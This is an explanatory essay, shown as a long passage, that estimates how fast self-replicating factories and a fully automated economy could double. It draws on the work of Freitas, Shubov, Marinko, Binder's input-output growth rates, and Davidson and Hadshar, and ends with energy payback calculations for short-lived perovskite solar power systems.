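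The choice of materials can also slow copying. To build the probe, the factory has to process about 108,000 kilograms of rock for every kilogram of dry mass (mass without fuel). Two-thirds of that rock is needed for molybdenum, which makes up a ninth of the probe's dry mass but less than two parts per million of the rock. Nearly all the molybdenum goes into the starship, so a factory that never leaves the solar system could avoid most of this mining.

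In 1995, Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a self-replicating colony of small robots for the desert. The robots would run on electrified ceramic tracks between solar cells and furnaces, and a high-temperature process using carbon would separate the common elements in ordinary dirt. The design relies on those elements because they are found everywhere, but Lackner and Wendt did not work out a full materials budget for the colony. Unlike a factory in space, the colony would also have air and people close enough to make repairs.

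Philip Metzger and colleagues dropped the requirement that a seed copy itself from the start. In their 2013 model of lunar industry, people on Earth operate the first machines by remote control, and each generation makes more of the next one's parts, until the industry runs itself and needs no imports. They calculated that 12 tonnes landed on the Moon over about 20 years could grow to 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots, and that 41 tonnes could grow to 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. The landed mass doubles fewer than four times in the first case and about ten times in the second, where each doubling takes about two years. The model assumes that engineers will develop each generation of machines on schedule.

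*Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) likewise starts small, with a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before it copies itself.

People would run Shubov's "guided" factory. He doubts that anyone can build a fully automatic one soon, and suggests that it may take the resources of a civilisation that already fills the solar system. Astronauts would operate the factory on Mercury, Mars or the asteroids, while people on Earth would control a lunar one remotely. The factory would make simple parts from local material and import the complicated ones. Shubov does not specify the seed mass or the doubling time, but he expects the set-up stage to take about ten years and a swarm of inhabited structures to follow after about 50 doublings.

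This uses human labour to solve the information problem, and the labour has to keep growing. By Shubov's account, the number of astronauts rises by a little less than a factor of two with each doubling, from tens of thousands after 10–12 doublings to a billion after 15–18 more. A population can't grow like that in 15 years. So a guided factory could lead to Type II, but not as quickly as the fast estimates require, unless AI replaces the astronauts. Remote control from Earth couldn't replace them on Mercury, because a signal takes four to twelve minutes each way.

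### A metallurgist's objections

Peter Marinko, who spent his career in industrial process engineering, complains in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) that discussions of self-copying machines cover the hardest part in a single phrase about mining local material and building a copy. He names four problems for interstellar probes, and three of them also apply inside the solar system. The fourth is ageing on a voyage of tens of thousands of years, which nobody has data on because no machine has run for much more than 50 years. A factory on Mercury would not have to make that voyage.

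First, concentrating the useful minerals is much harder than digging them up. On Earth people do this with water, air and gravity, which an asteroid lacks almost entirely. Magnetic and electrostatic separation might work there, but nobody has demonstrated either at industrial scale in microgravity, and both work poorly on fine, clinging dust. This is less of a problem on Mercury, which has 38% of the Earth's gravity, so heavy grains still settle.

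Freitas and Zachary have a formula for how much soil a factory must process to get enough of element n:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the finished product, Iₙ its share of the soil and Eₙ the fraction of it that the process recovers. Shubov gives the iron content of Mercury's soil as 0.6–1.7%, so even with perfect recovery, a kilogram of iron would take between 60 and 170 kilograms of soil. A kilogram of aluminium, which makes up 5–10% of the soil, would take 10 to 20 kilograms. Most of Mercury's iron is in the core, so early machines would do better to use aluminium and magnesium where possible.

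The next step is smelting. Metal production on Earth depends on carbon or hydrogen to pull oxygen or sulphur away from the metal, and on heat-resistant furnace linings. Making a lining requires a furnace that already has one. Marinko knows of no study that works through this loop step by step for raw soil, with every chemical recycled.

On Mercury, the carbon is probably less of a worry than the linings. Shubov cites measurements that put graphite at 1–3% of the surface soil, and proposes using it to smelt iron sulphide. Each kilogram of iron would use about 0.2 kilograms of carbon, which the same soil could easily supply. The Moon is much poorer in carbon. The linings are harder to assess. The seed could bring its first set from Earth, but the factory must eventually make its own. A commenter on Marinko's article recalls a chemist who worked on the problem and thought it would take a decade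 or two to solve, which is encouraging but second-hand.

The third problem Marinko raises is closure. He argues that the missing few percent are the hardest items to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation. Nearly all wire insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil or gas. Glass and ceramic insulation is brittle and heavy, and needs different machinery. Several commenters reply that carbon and water are enough to make plastics, and that many asteroids contain both.

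They are probably right for a small factory on Mercury, since Shubov estimates that the planet's polar craters hold at least 9 billion tonnes of ice. But continued growth would use up that ice, which contains about a billion tonnes of hydrogen. If insulation made up 1% of the factory's mass and had the composition of polyethylene, a factory that started at 100 tonnes would run out of hydrogen after about 33 doublings, with most of the planet still untouched. By then it would need another source of hydrogen, or insulation made without it.

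Marinko doesn't claim that physics forbids any of this, and he asks to be proven wrong with a flowsheet, the detailed plan of an industrial process. His argument is weaker where it depends on the seed being small. A probe bound for another star might have to weigh no more than 500 kilograms, but a seed for Mercury could arrive in hundreds of shipments. A seed a thousand times heavier would also need about ten fewer doublings to reach the same size.

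### Chips, wear and copying errors

Chips are slow to make for their weight. Freitas estimated that a one-tonne robot could produce or assemble about 1.6 grams of ordinary parts a second, or its own weight in a week. It could make only a thousandth of a gram of chips a second, so making its own weight in chips would take 32 years. The chip-makers his seed needed would have weighed more than the whole seed. He instead proposed letting half of a smaller group of general-purpose robots copy themselves for 267 years before converting them to chip-making.

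A factory that doubles every year must make all the chips for its copy within that year. By Freitas's 1980 figures, if chips were 1% of the factory's mass, about a fifth of the factory would have to be chip-making machinery. If they were 5%, it could not make enough chips even if it consisted entirely of that machinery. Chips now do far more per gram, so a modern design would need fewer of them. But Freitas based his estimate on the output of human workers and left out the weight of the chip plant itself.

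Freitas and Zachary suggest simplifying the design by building a system entirely from components of very limited complexity. A commenter on Marinko's article notes that older chips with coarser wiring survive radiation better than modern ones. Space also provides the vacuum that chip plants on Earth have to pay for. Crude electronics can control motors and furnaces but probably can't run the AI that directs them, so the AI would have to run on imported chips or stay on Earth and send instructions with a delay.

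Wear reduces growth directly. If a factory makes its own mass in a time T and its machines last for a time L on average, its net growth rate is

1/T − 1/L

Freitas took his spare-parts budget from an earlier starship design, and it allows for very little wear, less than 0.1% of the factory's mass a year. The same paper gives 30 years as the usual maximum working life of industrial plant. If the factory had to replace all its machinery that often, it would lose 3.3% a year while growing at 1.3%, and would shrink to nothing. The same loss would barely slow a factory that copies itself in one year. Wear is therefore a serious threat mainly to slow replicators, unless hard use in abrasive dust breaks the machines within a few years.

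Copying errors are easier to handle because each new machine is built from stored instructions, so a worn gear in the parent doesn't have to produce a worn gear in the copy. Damage to the instructions would pass down, but digital storage can guard against that. Freitas's seed carries six copies of the instructions, three of which its robots bury on the far side of the moon. The computers compare two copies and check a third if the two differ. Physical standards are harder to protect. If the gauges that check parts drift, the error passes to every later machine, so Freitas includes inspection robots to test the output of all the others.

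Optimists often point to living things. No organism smelts iron, but organisms have copied themselves for billions of years without a supervisor, which makes them useful evidence on errors and repair. They also show what closure requires. Freitas observes that people can reproduce only in a very specialised environment, with air, water and food that already contains proteins and vitamins.

### Whether AI could supply the missing skill

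Denain and Ho asked how much sooner a technology like this would arrive with a large number of capable AIs. In the published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, which bears on this question, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems with their robots, mines, power plants and chip factories could keep growing in number even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

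Cotra and Lee disagree most about robots. Cotra believes humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, so progress in AI would fix them. Lee thinks the bodies are also a problem. Robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human ones, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying. He cites a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The robots worked but are still not everywhere, and he suspects repairs and thin profits held them back.

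Lee expects machines to do 95–99% of the work in most jobs and people to do the rest, such as unloading a driverless truck. This is the closure problem applied to labour instead of parts. If people do 1% of the work, the same workforce can run an economy 100 times larger, which is 6.6 doublings. If they do 0.1%, the economy can double about ten times. Completing all 44 doublings with a constant workforce would require people to do less than one part in ten trillion of the work. So if Lee is right that people will keep even 1% of the work, the industrial explosion would stall early.

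Lee's other objection concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks it might take decades to restart the plants. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on these skills because automating them is profitable, and that AI may learn well enough to work out the rest by reading and by trial and error.

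On Earth, both answers have some force. In space the first one mostly fails, because nobody has run a smelter on Mercury and there are no experts to learn from, which leaves trial and error. Shubov guesses that designing just the system that shapes and assembles parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years of theory and experiment. A million AI systems that matched human experts could get through the theory in months. The experiments would take longer because each furnace has to be built and run until it fails, but thousands of trials could run in parallel on Earth before anything was launched.

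Cotra and Lee discuss an industry that starts with the Earth's existing mines, roads and spare parts, which a seed on Mercury would lack. But the seed can import chips for a while and needs to make only a few kinds of machine, whereas self-sufficient AI on Earth would have to make its own chips from the start. So Cotra's ten-year forecast is for a related but different achievement. If machines can't run an industry on Earth without people, they are very unlikely to manage it on Mercury.

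### What people have built so far

Nobody has built a self-copying factory. Shubov wrote in 2021 that none existed, and Marinko's July 2026 article treats the idea as still theoretical. In the late 1950s Lionel Penrose and others made simple devices that copied themselves, but only from prepared pieces, much like the robot with the fuse. The RepRap project, which began in Britain in 2005, produced a 3D printer that makes many of its own plastic parts, but its owner has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer by hand.

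Robots have also helped to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary report that Japan's Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open such a plant in late 1980, with 100 people supervising it. The robots there handled manufacturing, while the metal and chips came from ordinary industry. Cotra says that humanoid robots are now produced in the thousands or tens of thousands, and she agrees that they are not very useful yet.

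Individual steps have worked with extraterrestrial material or imitations of it. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made small amounts of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023, and in 2023 the space company Blue Origin said that it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil. Both steps are useful, but neither involved a machine making the equipment that did the work. A trial of self-replication on the Moon is not close either. A field guide to lunar industry, summarised in Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon*, describes 2025–2030 as an age of one-off government missions with little infrastructure.

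Marinko asks whether anyone has even drawn up the full process for turning asteroid rock into finished iron machine parts without supplies from Earth. A pilot plant much smaller than a whole factory would provide the first real evidence for premise 1 if it ran this process in a vacuum chamber and used the iron to replace its own worn parts.

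## How fast an automated economy could double with present methods

Nobody can yet measure how fast a factory on Mercury would copy itself, but governments record what every industry on Earth buys and what equipment it owns. From those records, researchers can calculate how fast the whole economy could copy itself if it no longer needed people. This tests premise 3, that industry can double in a year or less, on Earth, the easiest place for it. The Earth's economy as a whole already makes everything it uses, so closure is not a problem.

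### Why the number of workers limits growth

A workshop that buys a second lathe for each machinist does not make twice as many parts. Textbook models of growth express this with a formula such as

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K the stock of machines and buildings, and L labour. If K doubles and L stays the same, output rises by only 26%. After ten such doublings there are about a thousand times as many machines, but output is only ten times higher. If K and L both double, output doubles too. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, gives the reason: one could set up an identical copy of every existing production process.

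The copies need staff, though, and nobody can manufacture people, so beyond some point new factories stop being worth building. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes that, as a result, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out equipment.

If AI and robots can do all the work, factories can make robot workers as well as equipment. Doubling the stock of machines, robots included, then doubles output. The growth rate depends on how long that stock takes to make another of the same size.

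The Industrial Revolution may be a precedent. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that land had traditionally limited production, and that technology that let people substitute other things for land could have caused the take-off by itself.

### Steel and machines

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy ore and electricity, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables record the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

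Together the tables determine the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth an economy can reach if it reinvests everything it produces. John von Neumann, who also proved that a machine can copy itself, worked out how to calculate it. An imaginary economy with two products shows how the calculation works.

| To make one tonne a year of | Steel used up each year | Machines that must be in place |
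|---|---|---|
| Steel | none | 1/3 tonne |
| Machines | 1 tonne | 2/3 tonne |

Suppose this economy has 100 tonnes of machines, a third of them in steelworks and two-thirds in machine shops. The steelworks make 100 tonnes of steel a year, and the shops turn it into 100 tonnes of machines. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, 10 tonnes go on replacements and 90 tonnes add to the stock. The economy grows at a rate of 0.9 a year. New machines start work at once and help to make more, so growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is

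ln 2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.77 years

or about nine months.

Any other division of the machines gives slower growth at first. With 60 tonnes in the steelworks and 40 in the shops, the shops can make only 60 tonnes of machines a year, two-thirds of the steelmaking capacity is idle, and growth falls to 0.5. The fastest way to correct this is to put every new machine into the shops, which restores the best division, and growth of 0.9, in about nine months. The long-run rate therefore depends on production methods and wear, and the starting mix only causes a delay.

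For any number of industries the equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, A the materials used up per unit of output, B the equipment that must be in place, D the yearly replacement of worn equipment, and g the growth rate. Every unit of output has to go into one of the three uses on the right. Only one value of g allows all the industries to have positive outputs in fixed proportions, and this is the von Neumann growth rate.

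### The American figure

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) solved this equation for the United States, using 2017 tables covering 398 sectors. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay the same. The source is a series of blog posts, and he says he wrote the appendices with heavy help from AI.

With free labour and factories running their present hours, the rate is 0.61 a year. If factories ran around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, with normal stops for maintenance, it would be 0.85. If no machine ever stopped, it would be 1.38. He expects the rate for a robot economy to fall between 0.85 and 1.38.

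Binder also counts the cost of machine labour. He assumes a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to build. Working nearly all 8,760 hours of the year, it does the job of about four people, and at $30 an hour it pays for itself in six weeks. Replacing a worker also takes computing. A server costs about $425,000 with its share of the data centre and replaces about 130 people, or $3,300 per worker. With these costs, the growth rate under wartime hours is 0.79 a year, so output would grow by a factor of 2.2 in a year and double in ten and a half months.

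The next table adds his other corrections one after another, all with wartime hours. The last column converts each rate into the time 44 doublings would take. It isn't a forecast, since most of those doublings would have to happen in space with different machines.

| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 36 years |
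| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 39 years |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 12 months | 44 years |
| Delays of one month for equipment, six for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months | 52 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 95 years |

Robots and computing are the least certain of these costs. By Binder's own figures, if both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls by two-fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46, and doubling takes 18 months. Yet he writes in his later essay that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly". The tenfold case is plausible, since by his account humanoid robots now cost a few hundred thousand dollars, though manufacturers make them in small numbers.

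The estimate of computing cost could be wrong by more. It relies on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. In a comment posted as djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could be a strong drag on growth, but doubts they would last, because the cost of running AI keeps falling. "Drag" is an understatement, because at $3,300 a worker, a thousandfold increase means $3.3 million of hardware for every person replaced. Few firms would pay that, so growth of this kind would have to wait for cheaper AI.

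### Ore, oil and sunlight

Rapid growth would use up the best deposits first, and poorer ore takes more equipment to mine. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much. Metal mining is such a small part of the economy that the extra equipment would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

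Oil matters more, because building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the reserves. If oil and gas needed five times as much equipment, the rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.58. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

An economy that ran entirely on electricity from solar panels, with four hours of battery storage, would grow at 0.45 a year at the costs Binder projects for 2030, doubling in about a year and a half. With nuclear power the rate would be 0.50. Running factories around the clock on solar power would require more than four hours of storage to get through the night, and the extra batteries would slow growth. Collectors in orbit around the Sun wouldn't need storage for the night.

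### Waiting for factories

A machine that is still under construction makes nothing. Binder includes this by increasing the equipment each industry needs by a factor that grows with the delay. In the economy of steel and machines, if every new machine started work half a year after leaving the shop, the growth rate would have to satisfy

(g + 0.1) × e^(g/2) = 1

which gives g ≈ 0.63 instead of 0.9, and a doubling time of 13 months.

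In the American model, delays of five weeks for equipment and six months for buildings lower the rate from 0.79 to 0.66. Delays of six months for equipment and two years for buildings lower it to 0.46. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. The average delay is about half the building time, because materials keep arriving until just before the plant opens. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months.

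These delays are far shorter than Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year processing lag. If every machine in the steel economy took that long to start work, the economy would grow at a rate of about 0.22 per year and double in three years. Their loop grows much faster with the same delay because it leaves out the machines that do the work. Dismantling Mercury could take decades or more than a century, depending largely on which calculation better describes the industry there.

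### Who would buy it all

The people who own the machines will also want to use some of what they make. Economists usually model this choice as a balance between consuming now and having more later. In the standard version, the economy grows at

(g − ρ) / η

where g is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ = 0.1 a year and η = 1.5, a rate of 0.59 becomes 0.33, which is about what Binder reports. He notes that competition could push saving higher. If two equal countries can both grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the industry of the second after two years.

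These slower cases could also all happen together. Binder does not combine the tenfold robot and computing costs with the solar grid, the delays and consumption, but adding up the extra equipment each requires gives a growth rate of very roughly 0.14 a year, or a doubling every five years. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year takes six times as long to double, about 30 years. Even so, 44 doublings at five years each would take more than two centuries.

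A more basic objection is that factories make things because people want them, and people have no use for a new car every week. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, before counting new goods such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

This answer works for the first few doublings, since a tenfold increase takes only 3.3 of them, but not for a Dyson swarm. Shared among eight billion people, the Sun's output would give each person about 2,500 times the power that the whole world uses now, far more than anyone needs to live well. Industry would keep doubling to that scale only if its owners wanted power for something other than consumption, such as computing or competing with other owners.

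### Methods designed for human workers

The 2017 production methods suit an economy where labor is expensive and borrowing is cheap. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how much faster industry could grow by choosing better among current and past methods.

Offices, truck cabs and payroll software exist only because of people. Removing all such equipment raises the growth rate to 0.88, assuming building times match the fastest on record. Binder trusts this change more than the others.

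Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine does nearly all of its useful work when it is a negligible part of the economy. Building cheaper, less durable machines would free resources for growth now.

Older methods could also shorten the doubling time. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with machines, which raises output per worker but takes more equipment per tonne of output. A 1947 steel mill needed more people and less machinery than a 2017 one, so it can be replicated faster when labour costs almost nothing. Binder finds that the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy, assuming free labour, more than halved between 1947 and 2017. He then uses a computer to choose the cheapest method for each product from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017, including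 only goods similar enough to compare.

Using the comparisons Binder trusts most and removing the equipment only humans need, the economy would grow at a rate of 1.12 a year, doubling in seven and a half months. With every adjustment, the rate reaches 1.84, a doubling in four and a half months. His central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year. These figures leave out consumption, which would slow growth by about the same proportion as before, and he has not recalculated the effect of depleting ore and oil. Binder thinks existing methods cannot go much faster than this, so a doubling in weeks would take new technology.

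### The first doubling is the slowest

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which the American economy lacks. To reach that mix, machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to about 20%, and metal production from 0.6% to nearly 7%.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change across 71 sectors. In the model, a planner decides at each moment where new equipment should go, while people keep consuming at least as much as they do today. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity grows slowest because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of equipment relative to their output. Binder therefore uses electricity to measure the size of the whole economy.

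If half of output is invested and new equipment takes half a year to start work, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. With 30% invested and a delay of one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, and the first two together take more than ten. If all output were reinvested with no delays, the first doubling would take 2.4 years. If plants run around the clock, the number of robots grows from almost none to 20 million in about four years, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

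A simpler calculation explains why the start takes years. Suppose investors put a share s of the national income into a new robot industry, which then reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If an economy needs equipment worth v years of its output, the robot industry matches the old economy after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

years. With g = 0.6, v = 3 and s = 13%, T is 4.5 years. With s at only 0.1% it is 12.5 years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by just eight years, so even a small group of determined investors could start the process.

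The model's planner makes no mistakes and starts on the day machines can do everything. Real investors would hesitate, and the first automated building sites would probably be slow. But much of the shift towards machinery may happen before AI can do every job. Binder leaves both effects out because he sees no good way to estimate them.

### Chips

Several people suspect that chip production would limit growth, because chip plants are among the most complicated factories and take years to come into production. Binder, writing as djbinder, replies that chips are too small a part of the equipment to matter much in a mature robot economy, and that builders can make up for long delays by starting more plants earlier. In the third part of his series, his model gives chip plants and other heavy industries their own delays for building and commissioning. The resulting overall growth rate is 0.68,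 slightly higher than the 0.63 from a simpler model with one delay for buildings and one for everything else.

But if the economy grows at 0.79 a year and a chip plant takes three years to build, building ahead means that plants started today must supply an economy nearly 11 times larger. The firms that make the tools for those plants would have to grow first. A mature economy could already have enough toolmaking capacity, but today's economy would have to create it during the first few doublings. Binder's model of that period is too coarse to show the problem because it merges chips into a larger sector, and in his reply he admitted that he had not looked into it closely. The objection is therefore strong for the early years, when firms would need huge numbers of AI chips to replace human workers, and the delay could easily add several years to his four. The objection seems weaker as a limit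 on growth after that.

### A second route to the same answer

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar doubling time by a different route in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they published through the research group Forethought and call a rough research note. They expect AI to take over office work before physical work, so in an early stage people would still do the manual labour under AI's direction. For example, workers might wear cameras and microphones and receive advice as they work.

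They estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains.

- Workers become about twice as productive. In studies of mostly manual jobs, someone three standard deviations above the average produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker.
- Organisations become about three times as productive, roughly the gap between top firms and average ones.
- The manual workforce doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

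The product is 12, which they round to ten. This seems too high, partly because good workers tend to gather in well-run firms, so the first two gains partly overlap. Binder, who also considers the effect of better management, reports that a plant in the top tenth makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and that AI could close only about a third of such gaps.

Materials and energy are a bigger problem. Making ten times as many goods takes nearly ten times as much steel and electricity, unless workers also learn to waste far less. Existing factories could perhaps double their output by running nonstop, judging by how much Binder's growth rate rises with running hours. The rest of the tenfold gain would require new mines and power plants. In Binder's model, electricity can't double in less than two years, even if everything goes into growth. The first stage could therefore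 begin quickly, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, but the full gain would take years. It would also happen only once, adding 3.3 doublings.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and begin to make more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast it could double with present technology and unlimited AI labour by imagining humanoid robots that copy themselves without human help and build their own factories from scratch. They think the real doubling time would be towards the fast end of the resulting range, because people would help and owners would convert existing factories. They add that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

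Their main text estimates a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix that supports it ends with "a few years". At three years each, 44 doublings would take 132 years instead of 44. Binder's estimate agrees with theirs, which is some reassurance because he starts from equipment records and they start from robots. The two estimates aren't fully independent, though, because Davidson commented on Binder's drafts and both estimates assume that machines can do all the work.

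### Economists who expect very little

Most economists who have studied AI expect far less than this. Binder cites as typical a 2024 analysis by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, which puts AI's contribution to American output at about 1% over a decade. Binder says the analysis reaches that figure by essentially assuming that AI stays at its 2023 abilities.

Economists and Binder disagree mainly about how much work AI will do, and only a little about how economies grow. If AI can only help with some office tasks, production still needs nearly as many people as before, and output rises slightly. If machines can do everything, Binder's arithmetic applies. He writes that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen, which he accepts may be right. The historical record supports the economists, as discussed in Asterisk's debate, since American growth stayed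 near 2% a year while electricity and then computers spread, although all of those machines still needed people to run them.

Timothy B. Lee expects an economy between these two cases, in which people keep a small share of the work and so limit growth. Binder replies that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, because people whose tasks are automated can move into the remaining jobs. He thinks AI will have learned those jobs too by then.

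A twentyfold increase is 4.3 of the 44 doublings. Workers would also have to retrain and move as fast as the factories grew, and some, such as laid-off accountants, may not manage that. Binder has a stronger case for ignoring services such as babysitting on this question. People may still provide those services, which may become expensive and might come to dominate national income, but building a Dyson swarm requires growth only in physical production.

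### Whether anyone would stop it

Binder agrees that regulation would slow the spread of robots but doubts that it could stop them, because the profits would be so large and an automated economy could start almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have the larger industrial base. He also treats the time firms need to adopt AI as a delay of a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

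The argument about rivals is strong if many countries can begin on their own, but weaker while a few firms and governments control the most capable AI and the supply of advanced chips. Binder mentions that the American government briefly put export controls on one AI model days after its release. A few governments acting in agreement could hold back the others, at least until the others learned to make what they needed.

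For the fastest figures, Binder also assumes that permits and paperwork take no time. Regulation can therefore slow growth without banning anything. If planning approval added two years to every new building, the American rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49, even with equipment that arrived instantly.

When the forecaster Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, he wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This is true of the input-output calculation, which gives the fastest growth a fully automated economy could reach but does not estimate how likely full automation is or what the owners of the machines would choose to do. Binder argues that competition between firms and countries would make the explosion happen, and he offers reasons for this but no measurements.

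There is little evidence on how likely full automation is. *Explosive growth from substitution* concludes that present data are not very informative about how close AI is to replacing labour quickly, and suggests measuring what share of the cost of making AI still goes to human workers. Binder writes that today's systems are not close to doing all human work, and that his attempts to automate his job have failed.

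## How short the doubling time could become

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy using present production methods could double its output roughly once a year. Capturing the Sun's full output within a few years would require doubling times of weeks, which need technology that nobody has built yet. Denain and Ho could think of only one published attempt to work out what AI could build and how quickly, which is Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could copy as fast as possible.

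Binder starts with energy because it would be the main constraint on an all-electric economy. If American industry ran on solar panels built with today's methods, the electricity industry would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, including its equipment. The iron and steel industry would take 19 days, and the machine tool industry 29 days.

### Why energy payback limits growth

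A panel that takes 60 megajoules to make and delivers 5 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of 12 days.

Let T be the payback time and P the total power of all the panels. Each new watt of capacity costs as much energy as one watt delivers in time T. If all the power goes into making more panels, then

dP/dt = P / T

so capacity grows at a rate of 1/T and doubles every T × ln 2, or about 0.69 T. With a payback of 12 days, the doubling time is 8.3 days. It is shorter than the payback time because new panels start helping to build others before the old ones have repaid their cost. If only half the power goes into new panels, the doubling time is twice as long. Shortages of machines, labour or materials can only slow growth further.

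Critics of solar power often use a different measure, the energy return on investment, which is the energy a source delivers over its whole life divided by the energy spent on building it. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) argues that a self-copying industry in space could work with a return barely above one, because it would grow on energy it gathers for itself and people on Earth would give up nothing. Such an industry could grow, but only slowly, because its panels would wear out almost as soon as they had returned the energy spent on building them, leaving hardly any for growth.

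### The least energy a material can cost

Using less energy per kilogram of material, or using less material, would shorten the payback time. Physics sets a fairly tight limit on how far the energy per kilogram can fall.

Most iron ore is iron bound to oxygen. Separating the two takes at least 6.6 megajoules per kilogram of iron, whatever the process. Aluminium binds oxygen more tightly, so it takes at least 29 megajoules per kilogram. These minimums come from the Gibbs free energy, the least work that a chemical change requires at a given temperature and pressure.

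The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have hardly changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat. In an economy trying to copy its equipment quickly, building the extra equipment could slow growth more than the saved energy would speed it up.

Other materials have more room to save energy, but the savings are often hard to achieve. Copper sulphide ore releases energy when it reacts with oxygen, so the theoretical minimum energy for making copper from it is below zero. In practice, miners use energy to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Titanium production uses far more energy than the theoretical minimum, but every attempt to replace the current process has failed.

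The thermodynamic minimum energy for Binder's power system as a whole is a quarter to a third of what today's processes would use, so large gains have to come from using less material.

### A power plant built to last one year

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Most of their mass is there to help them survive decades outdoors. Binder instead designs panels to last one year. If capacity doubles every 16 days, panels more than a year old make up only about one in seven million of the total, so their failure hardly matters. Once growth stopped, the whole system would need rebuilding every year, but if panels took ten days to generate the energy used to make them, this would take only about 3% of the system's output.

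His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll across the ground and fix with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, each about half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre of panel weighs 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make, about half of it for the plastic. At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and the panel converts 40 watts of that to electricity. The panel alone would generate the energy used to make it in 28 hours.

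The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the panel. Copper cables collect the current, a converter at the centre of each hectare raises the voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power away. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust, supply power at night. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, but iron ore takes almost no energy to produce. With storage included, the system generates as much energy as was used to build it in 10.4 days with 1,000 kilometres of transmission, or 28 days with 3,000 kilometres.

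| Design | Energy payback | Shortest doubling, energy alone | Counting the factories | Counting factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

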